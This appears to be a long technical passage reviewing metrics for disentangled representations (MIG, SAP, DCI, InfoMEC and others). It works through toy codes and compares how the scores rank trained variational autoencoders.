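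| Duplicated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 |

All scores agree on the rotated code. Each row and each column of its table contains two equal entries (0.66 bits, or an R² of 0.5), so neither entry is larger, whether a score compares units or factors. MIG and the Modularity score give opposite results for the duplicated and merged codes.

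In the merged code, the live unit is 4·f1 + f2. It carries the full 2 bits about each factor and the idle unit carries none, so the mutual information gap is at its maximum for both factors. The live unit's R² is 0.94 for f1 and 0.06 for f2, because f1 accounts for sixteen times as much of the unit's variance. SAP is the average of these two values, 0.5. With R², a code whose single live unit is a weighted sum of K independent factors gets a SAP of 1/K, whatever the weights.

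The accuracy column is harder to interpret. Three thresholds on the merged unit recover f1 without error but get only 7 of the 16 combinations right for f2, because f2 cycles through its values four times. Kumar and colleagues specify, in half a sentence, that an idle unit counts as 0. The gaps are therefore 1 for f1 and 0.44 for f2, and the merged code scores almost as high as the one-to-one code. In the dropped code, the f1 unit predicts f2 correctly a quarter of the time, so the missing factor still has a gap of 0.25. If the idle unit counted at chance level instead, SAP would be considerably lower, at 0.47 for the merged code and 0.38 for the dropped code.

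Merging also happens in trained models. Yamada, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *FAVAE*, trained variational autoencoders on the paths of a point moving towards one of two goals. The paths curved inward or outward to five different degrees, giving 20 combinations. With a large β, all three factors could end up in one unit, and MIG became large. This is to be expected, since one unit can encode all 20 combinations and each additional active unit adds to the training penalty. Yamada and colleagues kept MIG as their metric but excluded such models from their experiments.

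Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) point out in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* that the two gap scores also don't measure how many units a factor is spread across. A factor copied into two units scores zero, the same as one copied into ten. Julka and colleagues consider a MIG of zero too harsh for a factor copied into just two units.

When a factor is an angle, its score can depend heavily on which measure of dependence fills the table. Suppose a model encodes rotation by its sine and its cosine, the arrangement that Ridgeway and Mozer defend. Each value of either unit fits about two angles, so each unit's mutual information with rotation is about 1 bit below the maximum, and rotation's term in MIG is close to zero. The R² between an angle from 0° to 360° and its sine is 6/π², or about 0.61, while for the cosine it is 0, so SAP gives rotation a gap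 of 0.61. If the data set measured the angle from a starting line 45° away, both values of R² would be 0.30 and the gap would vanish, even though the model and the images were the same. The Modularity score gives both units a perfect score in either case, provided they do not depend on other factors.

### Chen and colleagues' case against classifier scores

Chen and colleagues argue that MIG detects axis alignment, is unbiased for all hyperparameter settings, and applies to any distribution of codes. In their comparison, the FactorVAE score has only the first of these properties, and the beta-VAE score has none. The comparison does not include SAP.

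They use "axis alignment" to mean that each factor should be related to only one unit, which is compactness. To find evidence against the beta-VAE score, they trained 200 beta-VAEs and looked for models on which it disagreed with MIG. The two scores generally agreed on the most disentangled models. The model on which the scores disagreed most ranked above 75% of the others by the beta-VAE score but above only 26% by MIG. In that model, only scale seemed to have its own unit. The units for position were not aligned with the horizontal and vertical directions, and two units both encoded rotation, turning the shape in opposite directions.

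This model mixes the two positions, which violates modularity under any definition, and the beta-VAE score should have detected this. It also duplicates rotation in mirrored units, which Ridgeway and Mozer would not count as a fault. The FactorVAE score fails the stated criterion too, because it gives the duplicated code 100%. MIG detects mixing only when the mixing spreads a factor over several units, so it stays at 1 for the merged code, which mixes factors inside a single unit.

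The argument about bias is stronger. Chen and colleagues computed the beta-VAE score for 20 trained models and raised L, the number of image pairs per example. The scores rose and moved closer together, as Fil and colleagues also found, and the ranking of the models changed. Chen and colleagues add that even a perfectly stable classifier would not help, because the problem lies in how the examples are built. The definition of MIG has no such setting, but its estimators do, and the common one requires a number of bins.

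The claim that MIG is general needs the most qualification. Mutual information is defined for codes of any distribution, including units that are vectors or categories, and it detects nonlinear relations. But Chen and colleagues' estimator assumes that the factors take discrete values and that we know which images each value can produce. Do and Tran argue that this restricts the original MIG to synthetic data like dSprites.

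### Estimating the mutual information

Chen and colleagues use the encoder's distributions instead of bins. For each image, the encoder outputs a bell curve for every unit. Averaging these curves over all images that share a factor value gives the unit's density for that value, and averaging over the whole data set gives its overall density. The mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second, taken over sampled values of the unit. With 10,000 samples for each factor value, the computation usually takes a few minutes.

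Ridgeway and Mozer's 20 bins of equal width are simpler, but they can hold at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and three of the five dSprites factors have more entropy than that. Consider a perfect code with one unit per factor, each a linear copy of its factor's values. The bins separate all shapes and scales, but they merge most neighbouring positions and all 40 orientations in pairs. The terms in MIG are then 1 for shape and scale, 0.85 for each position and 0.81 for orientation, so the perfect code scores 0.90.

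Using more bins recovers this information. In Do and Tran's tests on dSprites, a metric closely related to MIG rose with the number of bins and levelled off above about 200. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the number of bins matters mainly when comparing values from different papers.

Bins also cause an error in the other direction. In a finite sample, even a unit of pure noise will by chance land in some bins slightly more often for some factor values. For B bins, V factor values and N examples, the usual approximation for this spurious information is

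(B − 1)(V − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 20 bins and 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.05 bits for rotation and 0.003 bits for shape. These errors have little effect on the MIG score of a factor that the code has dropped, because they are about equal for all noisy units and mostly cancel when the second-highest mutual information is subtracted from the highest.

The Modularity score compares different factors for the same unit, so the errors do not cancel. It also divides by the unit's largest entry, which hides how small the entries are. On dSprites, a noise unit's entries are proportional to 39 for rotation, 31 for each position coordinate, 5 for scale and 2 for shape, which gives a score of about 0.68. This score does not depend on the number of examples or bins, so a larger sample does not help. A ten-unit code with one clean unit for one position coordinate and nine noise units would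 get a Modularity score of about 0.71, although it has lost four of the five factors. Leaving out idle units, as in the small examples, prevents this.

Another choice is whether to compute the table from the mean vector or from drawn values. Suppose we add to the one-to-one code a third unit with mean 0.001·f1 and noise of standard deviation 1. Its drawn values contain less than a millionth of a bit of information about f1. But its mean takes four distinct values, and bins fitted to the unit's own range separate them. An estimate from the means therefore gives this unit the full 2 bits, so f1's gap drops to zero and MIG falls from 1 to 0.5. The squared correlation also ignores scale, which may be why Kumar and colleagues set the entries of inactive units to 0.

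Do and Tran found both effects in trained models. Ridgeway and Mozer's table, which is computed from means, usually overestimated noisy units. Do and Tran also compared the original MIG estimator with the version by Locatello and colleagues, which uses means and fits the bins to each unit's range. The latter usually gave higher values for beta-VAEs with β of 20 or more, probably because their codes are noisy and the mean leaves out the noise.

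Do and Tran call the use of means theoretically incorrect. That seems too strong, because researchers normally pass the mean vector, without the noise, to later steps, and a score should describe the code they use. The problem is that both versions are called MIG, although they can give quite different values for the same model.

Modularity can still rank models oddly when it is computed from sampled values. Do and Tran computed the score with and without sampling, and both versions often ranked ordinary variational autoencoders above FactorVAEs, although FactorVAEs did better on the paper's other measurements and in the traversals.

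### MIG-sup, RMIG and JEMMIG

Three later scores are meant to fix flaws in MIG. *MIG-sup* measures the property that MIG leaves out. For each unit, it takes the mutual information with the most strongly related factor, subtracts that with the second, and divides the difference by the unit's entropy. On the five codes, leaving out idle units, it matches the Modularity score, giving 1 to the one-to-one, duplicated and dropped codes and 0 to the merged and rotated codes. With more factors, it is stricter than the Modularity score. A unit with equal information about two of five factors gets 0 from MIG-sup but 0.75 from the Modularity score.

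Julka and colleagues criticise the division by the unit's entropy because it means that losing information about a factor need not lower MIG-sup. For example, a unit that records only whether f1 is at least 2 has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it about f1, so MIG-sup is 1. MIG divides by the factor's entropy instead and gives f1 a term of 0.5. The two scores complement each other, but anyone who reports both has to decide how to rank a model that does better on only one.

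*RMIG*, or robust MIG, keeps the gap but estimates mutual information differently. Chen and colleagues start from a factor value and consider which images it produces, whereas Do and Tran start from an image and use its recorded label. RMIG therefore works for any labelled collection, with continuous labels sorted into bins. Do and Tran also use sampled values and the same range, from −4 to 4, for every unit, so a unit whose mean varies by a thousandth no longer looks informative. On dSprites, RMIG gives nearly the same results as the original MIG.

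They also warn against dividing the gap by the factor's entropy, since this favours unbalanced factors. Their example is CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Wearing glasses is rare and has an entropy of 0.35 bits, while smiling has almost 1 bit. A gap of 0.1 bits would therefore count as 0.29 for glasses but only 0.10 for smiling. Without the division, though, factors with many values dominate the average.

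Even in normalised form, the values on CelebA are low. A FactorVAE with 65 units scored 0.17 for having a fringe, 0.10 for smiling and 0.006 for being male. On dSprites, the same training method scored about 0.72 for each position and 0.71 for scale, but only 0.24 for shape and 0.05 for rotation. These five scores average 0.49, but that average doesn't show that the model handles three factors well and two badly.

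RMIG still gives the merged code full marks. Do and Tran therefore add *JEMMIG* (joint entropy minus mutual information gap), which also takes account of whatever else the best unit encodes. For one factor f, it is

JEMMIG(f) = H(u₍₁₎, f) − I(u₍₁₎; f) + I(u₍₂₎; f),

where H(u₍₁₎, f) is the entropy of the best unit and the factor taken together. Lower is better. The first two terms add up to zero only if the unit and the factor determine each other exactly. If the unit also encodes a second factor, the joint entropy rises.

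JEMMIG is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 bits for the one-to-one code. For the merged code it is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 bits, because the live unit has an entropy of 4 bits and determines both factors. The duplicated code also gets 2 bits, because the second copy adds its own 2 bits of information. The rotated code gets 4 bits. The dropped code averages 2 bits if we leave out the idle unit, with 0 for f1 and 4 for f2. Unlike MIG and RMIG, JEMMIG separates the one-to-one code from all four others, but it gives merging, duplication and loss the same score.

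JEMMIG's weakness is that it penalises any extra detail in a unit. In the FactorVAE that Do and Tran tested, RMIG was almost equal for scale and horizontal position, at 0.71 and 0.72, but normalised JEMMIG was clearly worse for scale, at 0.34 against 0.29. Do and Tran explain that a unit divided into 100 bins fits 32 positions better than six sizes. JEMMIG also keeps rising as the bins get finer, although the order of the models stays the same. A unit that followed size smoothly would therefore score worse because dSprites contains only six sizes.

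## The DCI scores and their extensions

MIG, SAP and the Modularity score compare one unit with one factor at a time, so they can miss a unit that only records whether two yes-or-no factors, f1 and f2, differ, even though that unit and a second one that copies f2 together determine f1. Eastwood and Williams instead train a probe on the whole code for each factor, and fill the table with how much the probe relies on each unit. Their framework is called DCI after its three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

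### Two entropies and a prediction error

For K factors and L units, the procedure is as follows.

1. For each factor, train a probe to predict its value from the whole code.
2. Collect the importances in a matrix, where Rᵢⱼ ≥ 0 states how much the probe for factor j relies on unit i.
3. Divide each unit's importances by their sum. This gives shares Pᵢⱼ over the factors, and the unit's disentanglement is one minus their entropy.
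4. Divide each factor's importances by their sum. This gives shares Qᵢⱼ over the units, and the factor's completeness is one minus their entropy.
5. Record each probe's prediction error on new examples. This is the factor's informativeness.

In symbols,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ and Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ.

The bases of the logarithms keep both scores between 0 and 1. A unit scores 1 if it matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. Overall disentanglement is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance in the matrix. Units with little importance therefore barely affect the average, so there is no need to choose a threshold for removing them. Completeness and informativeness are unweighted averages over the factors.

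A small matrix with two factors and three units shows the arithmetic.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for f1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Importance for f2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Unit's disentanglement | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | |
| Unit's weight | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | |

Unit 2 has importances of 0.1 and 0.3, which become shares of 0.25 and 0.75. Their entropy is 0.81 bits, so the unit scores 0.19. The weighted average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.19 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.84, compared with 0.73 if all units counted equally. In the completeness calculation, f1 has shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. Dividing by log₂ 3 converts this to base 3 and gives 0.30, so f1 scores 0.70. The same steps give 0.44 for f2, and the average is 0.57.

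The scores also depend on the number of factors and units, because these numbers set the bases of the logarithms. A unit that matters equally for two factors has a disentanglement of 0 if there are only two factors, but 0.57 if there are five. The Modularity score is less strict and gives the unit 0.75 in the five-factor case. A factor that relies equally on two units has a completeness of 0.50 in a code of four units and 0.70 in a code of ten, even if the six extra units are idle.

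### How the probe enters

The definition doesn't specify how to measure "importance", and the measure depends on the kind of probe. Eastwood and Williams tried two probes. The first, the lasso, is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. They scale all units and factors to the same variance, then use a unit's absolute weight as its importance. The second is a random forest, where each tree repeatedly splits the examples according to whether some unit exceeds a threshold. A unit's importance is its share of the splits. Many later users prefer gradient boosted trees, which are trained one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. With these, a unit's importance is usually how much the splits on it reduce the error.

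Tree importances are shares, so they add up to 1 for every factor. Lasso weights do not.

Eastwood and Williams tested the framework on images of a teapot that vary in five factors: azimuth (horizontal viewing angle), elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. InfoGAN, one of their four models, trains an image generator together with a network that recovers part of the generator's input from the image. The errors below are fractions of each factor's standard deviation, and lower is better.

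| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| beta-VAE, β = 6 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The forest raises every disentanglement score and swaps the ranking of the two autoencoders, although their scores are so close that the swap may mean little. InfoGAN has the lowest informativeness error with the lasso but the highest of the three neural networks with the forest. Much of this change comes from azimuth, for which the ordinary autoencoder's error falls from 0.61 with the lasso to 0.14 with the forest. Its code therefore did contain the angle, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

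Azimuth also lowers completeness. With the random forest, InfoGAN's completeness score is 0.59 for azimuth and at least 0.91 for every other factor. Two of the units used to predict azimuth look like a scaled sine and cosine. Like Ridgeway and Mozer, Eastwood and Williams expect an angle to be encoded this way, but they keep completeness as a criterion.

They also held back a set of images, roughly the red teapots seen from above, to test the models and probes on combinations of factors absent from their training data. InfoGAN's error with the random forest rose from 0.13 to 0.31, while the ordinary autoencoder's rose from 0.09 to 0.15. In this one comparison, the code with the highest disentanglement generalized worse to new combinations.

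The probe's settings affect the scores even when its type is fixed. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) trained forests of 100 trees at several maximum depths on the codes of three models. Disentanglement and completeness changed a great deal with depth, and Hsu and colleagues warn that both are easy to overestimate unless the depth is chosen for the best predictions. This is presumably because a shallow tree can make only a few splits, so the importance concentrates on a few units. They add that an earlier version of the study by Locatello and colleagues did not tune the depth.

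In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) treated the raw pixels of MPI3D, a dataset of robotic-arm images, as a code. With a neural network as the probe, the pixels scored 0.22 for disentanglement and a beta-VAE scored 0.46. With a random forest, the pixels scored 0.84 and the beta-VAE 0.39. The random-forest result is awkward for the metric because raw pixels are clearly not disentangled. The pixels probably scored so high because a forest choosing among thousands of them seldom needs the same one for two factors.

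### The five codes under two conventions

The next table applies DCI to the small codes with two four-valued factors. The lasso columns use raw absolute weights and a negligible penalty. The forest columns assume trees deep enough to fit the factors and importances that sum to 1 for each factor. Informativeness here is the share of a factor's variance that the probe explains, so 1 is best.

| Code | D, lasso | C, lasso | I, lasso | D, forest | C, forest | I, forest |
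|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| Merged | 0.28 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| Dropped | 1 | f1 1; f2 undefined | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The duplicated code has two identical units for each factor. Disentanglement is 1 whichever copy the probe uses, because both serve the same factor. Completeness is 0.5 if the probe divides the importance evenly and 1 if it uses only one copy. The definition does not determine which happens, so a detail of the software can change the score by half its range. The lasso penalty is the same however a weight is divided between two identical units, and a common fitting procedure gives the whole weight to the first unit it updates. Trees that break ties at random split on the two copies about equally often, while trees that always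 take the first column never use the second copy.

In the merged code, one live unit carries 4·f1 + f2. A forest can recover both factors from it. Because each factor's importances sum to 1 across units, this unit has an importance of 1 for both factors, and disentanglement is 0. Raw lasso weights give a higher disentanglement score, 0.28. They equal the unit's correlations with the factors, 0.97 and 0.24, which give shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Completeness is 1 under both conventions, and so is MIG.

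The dropped code's score depends most on the convention. The code has a unit for f1, an idle unit, and nothing for f2. The lasso weights for f2 are zero, so the live unit matters only for f1 and disentanglement is 1. A forest trained to predict f2 has to split on something, so it splits on small accidental patterns in the live unit. That unit then receives the whole importance of 1 for f2, although it has no information about f2. It appears to serve both factors equally, and disentanglement falls to 0. The score falls for the wrong reason, since the live unit encodes only f1, even if a low score may seem right for a code with a missing factor.

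Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that when a code copies some of the independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows. Their proof assumes that the importances for a dropped factor are near zero. It also weights completeness by importance, which removes the undefined entry in the table. Yet they report that in an experiment with ten factors, disentanglement declines steadily as factors are dropped. Normalising each factor's importances to sum to 1 could explain the decline. If the importance for each dropped factor then spreads evenly over the surviving units, disentanglement is 0.86 for a code that keeps nine of ten factors and 0.35 for one that keeps five. Anyone who reports DCI should therefore state how they normalised the importances and which probe produced them.

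### Explicitness from the loss-capacity curve

Informativeness has a related ambiguity. A high error can mean that the information is missing, or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Eastwood and Williams acknowledged that with a linear probe their informativeness score partly overlaps with disentanglement. DCI-ES separates the two questions by training probes of increasing capacity and plotting the loss of each, which gives a *loss-capacity curve*. Informativeness becomes one minus the lowest loss that any of the probes reaches. *Explicitness* (E) depends on how much capacity it takes to get there:

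E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

A is the area between the curve and the code's lowest loss, up to the smallest capacity that reaches this loss. The capacities run from κ_min to κ_max, ℓ_base is the loss of a guess that ignores the code, and ℓ_best is the best possible loss, usually 0. The denominator is the value A would have if the loss fell in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best.

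Suppose the guess has a loss of 1 and there are three probes, with capacities 0, 1 and 2. A noisy copy of a factor gives a loss of 0.1 with all three probes. Its loss curve is flat, so A = 0 and E = 1, but its informativeness is 0.9. A tangled code that keeps all the information about the factor gives losses of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. For this code, A = (0.8 + 0.3)/2 + (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.7 and the denominator is 1, so E = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, but its informativeness is 1.

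A code with no information about a factor also has a flat curve, since every probe does as badly as the guess, so its explicitness for that factor is 1. The dropped code gets this perfect score for f2. Only informativeness shows that f2 is missing, so E can be misleading when reported alone.

Explicitness also depends on the type of probe. On MPI3D, Eastwood and colleagues scored a code made by mixing the true factor values linearly. Its explicitness was 1.0 with neural-network probes, which start from a linear probe, but 0.72 with random forests, because a tree can split on only one unit at a time and needs many splits to undo a mixture. Its disentanglement was below 0.2 with both. With neural-network probes, the beta-VAE scored much higher than an ordinary variational autoencoder on disentanglement (0.46 against 0.15) but almost the same on explicitness (0.74 against 0.71). This supports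 treating the two as separate properties.

Capacity is hard to define for neural networks. Eastwood and colleagues measure it by counting how many more parameters a probe has than a linear probe. They compared logarithmic and linear scales for this count, and the order of the codes stayed essentially the same except for raw pixels.

Larger codes have an advantage in explicitness because they give even a linear probe more weights. On MPI3D, autoencoders with 10 and 500 units had almost equal informativeness (0.99 and 1.0), but explicitness was 0.72 for the smaller code and 0.93 for the larger one. DCI-ES therefore adds *size*, the number of factors divided by the number of units, so that readers can see when high explicitness comes with a large code. Size is 0.7 for the 10-unit code and 0.01 for the 500-unit code.

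To test whether explicitness is useful, Eastwood and colleagues took 30 codes from three kinds of autoencoder and made 14 tasks. Seven asked for a random weighted sum of the factors, and seven asked whether a given factor was above its median. When linear probes solved the tasks, average performance had a correlation of 0.96 with explicitness and 0.15 with disentanglement. With shallow trees, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80. The result for linear probes is not very surprising, because the tasks are simple functions of the same factors that the explicitness score uses, and if a linear probe can read each factor from a code, it can also read their sums. The result for trees suggests that disentanglement matters more to a user whose predictor uses one unit at a time.

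### When perfect scores identify the factors

DCI-ES also connects the scores to identifiability, the statistical question of whether a method recovers the true factors, and up to what changes. Suppose there are as many units as factors. If disentanglement is 1, each unit matters for only one factor. If completeness is also 1, each factor relies on only one unit, so the importance matrix matches units to factors one to one. If the probe also predicts every factor perfectly, the code must contain the factors themselves, in some order and possibly in altered form.

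How a unit can differ from its factor depends on the probe. With a linear probe whose absolute weights supply the importances, each unit equals its factor up to sign, provided both have the same variance. With a nonlinear probe that is differentiable and invertible, each unit is some invertible function of its factor. When the smallest probe is linear, informativeness and explicitness of 1 guarantee only that a linear transformation of the code recovers the factors, as in the rotated code.

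The nonlinear result requires that a unit's importance be zero exactly when the probe ignores that unit. Neural networks have no built-in importances, so Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, which measures each unit's average contribution to the prediction across different sets of the other units. A unit that helps on some examples and hurts on others can get an importance of zero even though the probe uses it. They acknowledge that SAGE may therefore fail the condition, so the theorem may not cover the neural-network scores they report. Random forests meet the condition on importances but are not invertible. The results also concern only scores of exactly 1, which trained models do not reach, and give no bound on how far a code with scores of 0.9 can be from the factors.

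### InfoMEC

Hsu and colleagues blame many of DCI's problems on fitting a flexible probe to all units at once. Their alternative, *InfoMEC*, returns to mutual information between single units and single factors. They divide each entry by the factor's entropy, as in MIG, and remove inactive units. The modularity score, InfoM, takes each unit's largest entry as a fraction of the sum of its entries, averages this over the units, and rescales the result:

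InfoM = (average fraction − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

A unit with equal information about all K factors has a fraction of 1/K, so a code made up of such units scores 0. The compactness score, InfoC, applies the same calculation to each factor across the units. The explicitness score, InfoE, is the fraction by which a linear probe on the whole code reduces the loss compared with a constant guess. For a continuous factor, this fraction equals R².

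Hsu and colleagues prefer the fraction to a gap between the top two entries because the gap ignores all the smaller entries. For continuous units, they estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring examples instead of using bins. Their results hardly changed with the number of neighbours, but when they tried bins, InfoM and InfoC depended drastically on the choice of bins.

On the small codes, InfoM equals the Modularity score. InfoC is 0.33 for the duplicated code, while MIG is 0 and DCI completeness can range from 0.5 to 1. For the merged and dropped codes, removing the idle unit leaves only one unit, so the InfoC formula divides zero by zero. InfoE, with the factors treated as numbers, is 0.5 for those two codes and 1 for the rest.

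InfoMEC removes the dependence on tree depth but has other weaknesses. Its table covers only pairs of one unit and one factor, so it misses the unit described at the start of this section, which matters only in combination with others. Hsu and colleagues remove a continuous unit only if its range is below a twentieth of the largest, and InfoM counts all remaining units equally. A unit of pure noise with a normal range therefore counts as much as any other, even though its fraction is a ratio of estimation errors. DCI would give such a unit almost no weight, at least with a lasso.

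In experiments by Hsu and colleagues with several kinds of model on four data sets, the rank correlation between InfoMEC and forest-based DCI was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. In the main comparison, the two compactness scores put their new model and a β-TCVAE in opposite orders. The new model, an autoencoder whose units can each take only ten values, averaged 0.50 on InfoC against 0.59 for the β-TCVAE, but 0.47 against 0.27 on DCI completeness. Hsu and colleagues trust InfoC here because the β-TCVAE penalises units that share information, so it should be compact. This reasoning is plausible and goes against their own model, but it relies on what the penalty should achieve, without an examination of the codes.

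### Three numbers or one

Several scores are worth reporting because they measure different faults. In 1997, Yang and Amari proposed an error measure for linear codes that adds a term for mixed units to a term for scattered factors. Eastwood and Williams keep the two terms separate because their sum does not distinguish a code that merges factors from one that duplicates them. The case for adding informativeness is equally strong, because a lasso gives the dropped code the same disentanglement score as the one-to-one code.

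However, separate scores often don't identify a single best representation. On MPI3D with neural-network probes, the beta-VAE scored 0.46 for disentanglement and 0.74 for explicitness. An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.16 and 0.82, with slightly higher informativeness. Eastwood and colleagues reasonably say that the best representation depends on the application, but someone who has to choose one of 200 training runs, or show that a new method beats an old one, needs a rule for combining the scores.

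Users tend to pick one score. Hsu and colleagues rank modularity as the most important of their three, with compactness a distant third. They argue that a code with more active units than factors can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because if each unit encodes only one factor, some factor must have at least two units. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives the same reason for putting modularity first. Joshi and colleagues observe that papers on identifiability routinely report a single score, and that those using DCI report only disentanglement. They found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and on separating mixed signals. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, the average correlation after matching each factor to one unit, nine on R² and two on DCI.

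Using disentanglement alone discards the main benefit of the framework. For the dropped code, disentanglement is also the score that changes most between probes.

### Sequences and groups of units

In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) extended DCI to data that change over time and built a benchmark of six data sets of video, audio and time series. Some factors, such as a person's identity, stay constant through a sequence, while others, such as a facial expression, change. Their models may use several units for one factor, so the modularity score, DCI-M, measures whether each *group* of units affects a single factor. DCI-C measures whether a small set of units controls each factor, and DCI-E measures how well the code predicts each factor. To get one vector per sequence, they concatenate the codes for all time steps.

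Grouping matters because of this flattening. Suppose a model has ten units and each sequence has 16 steps, which gives 160 columns. A unit that holds a person's identity then takes up 16 of them. If a probe spread importance evenly across those 16 columns, ordinary completeness would be 1 − log₁₆₀ 16, or about 0.45, even though the model used only one unit. Scoring the 16 columns as a group avoids this.

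Someone then has to decide which units belong together. Barami and colleagues automate this in two ways. The first method trains a classifier for each factor and uses its feature importances, much as DCI does. The second swaps a set of units between two examples, decodes the result, and uses a trained judge to identify the factor that changed. The second method is slower but can catch combinations of units that the first may miss. A score that uses the same importances used to choose the groups will tend to be too high, so it would be safer to choose the groups on one part of the data and compute the scores on another.

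For the time series, Barami and colleagues use DCI without their swap-based scores. A judge can check a video after its hair colour is swapped, but the result of swapping the month in a series of air-quality readings is hard to interpret.

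## How far the scores agree on trained models

The five small codes show that the scores can disagree, but not how often they do on codes that networks learn. The choice of score would hardly matter if training mostly produced codes like the one-to-one and rotated codes, on which nearly all the scores agree. To measure agreement in practice, researchers score many trained models with every metric and compare the rankings. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores order the models identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

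### The largest comparison

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) made the first large-scale comparison in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their 2020 study, *A Sober Look*, extended it from six scores to seven and from seven data sets to eight. For the 2020 study, they trained six kinds of variational autoencoder: the β-VAE, the FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and the AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets more information into the code during training. Each method has a regularisation strength, which controls how hard training pushes towards disentanglement, and they tried six values of it. They used 50 random seeds (starting points) for each combination, which gave 6 × 6 × 50 = 1,800 models per data set, or 14,400 in total. All models had ten units and the same network architecture.

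Three of the eight data sets are harder versions of dSprites. Color-dSprites gives each shape a random colour, Noisy-dSprites puts the white shape on a background of random noise, and Scream-dSprites puts it on a random patch of Munch's *The Scream*. The others are dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D.

Locatello and colleagues found strong rank correlations on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites among all the scores except Modularity and, in part, the interventional robustness score. The correlations were mild on the other five data sets. The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well with each other, which is unsurprising because both test whether one can tell which factor was held fixed. MIG and DCI disentanglement did too, which is odd because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity.

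These results depend on the models compared. Kim and Mnih, for example, found only a loose relation between the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, one of the pairs that agree most closely in these results.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. When Locatello and colleagues recomputed every score with 10,000 examples, they got comparable results.

Idle units probably contribute to the Modularity score's weak agreement with the other scores, because they can get a fairly high value although they carry no information. Locatello and colleagues describe no step that removes idle units from this score, so the score of a model with several idle units would depend partly on how many it has.

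The interventional robustness score's disagreement with the others is harder to explain. This score measures how far a unit shifts when one factor stays fixed and the others change. Locatello and colleagues argue that, for independent factors, tests that fix a factor and tests that vary it are equivalent in theory, so this score should rank models much as the FactorVAE score does. They suspect that the difference comes from how the score is computed. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello adds that the score mainly measures robustness and often disagrees with the others. For example, DIP-VAE-I models consistently score lower on it than other models do, but about as well on the other scores.

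### Where the differences between models come from

Locatello and colleagues also calculated how much of each score's variance the method and its regularisation strength explain. Averaged over scores and data sets, the method alone explains 37% of the variance, and the method and strength together explain 59%. The remaining 41% is due to the random seed. The percentage explained by method and strength together differs greatly between scores.

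| Score | dSprites | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE score | 64% | 5% |
| FactorVAE score | 55% | 41% |
| MIG | 71% | 60% |
| SAP | 57% | 13% |
| DCI disentanglement | 77% | 67% |
| Modularity score | 38% | 49% |
| Interventional robustness | 90% | 97% |

On Cars3D, the training settings explain 97% of the variance in the robustness score but only 5% of the variance in the beta-VAE score. The Pearson correlation between the two scores can therefore be at most √(0.97 × 0.05) + √(0.03 × 0.95), or about 0.39, whatever they are meant to measure.

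The correlation for the beta-VAE score is only 5% because the score reaches its maximum on Cars3D. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (Cao, Nai and colleagues, 2022) lists results for the best setting of each method, taken from the logs of this experiment. On Cars3D, all six methods have an average beta-VAE score of 100.0%, with no spread between seeds. A score at its maximum can't rank models, so its weak correlation with the other scores is little evidence of whether it measures the same property. Cars3D has only three factors, and a model can easily get a high beta-VAE score even if it misses one of them.

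### What a strong correlation leaves open

People use these scores to decide which of two models is better, so the share of model pairs that two scores order differently is easier to interpret than their rank correlation. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution (a simplification), two scores with a rank correlation of 0.9 order about 14% of pairs differently. The share is about 20% at a correlation of 0.8 and about a third at 0.5.

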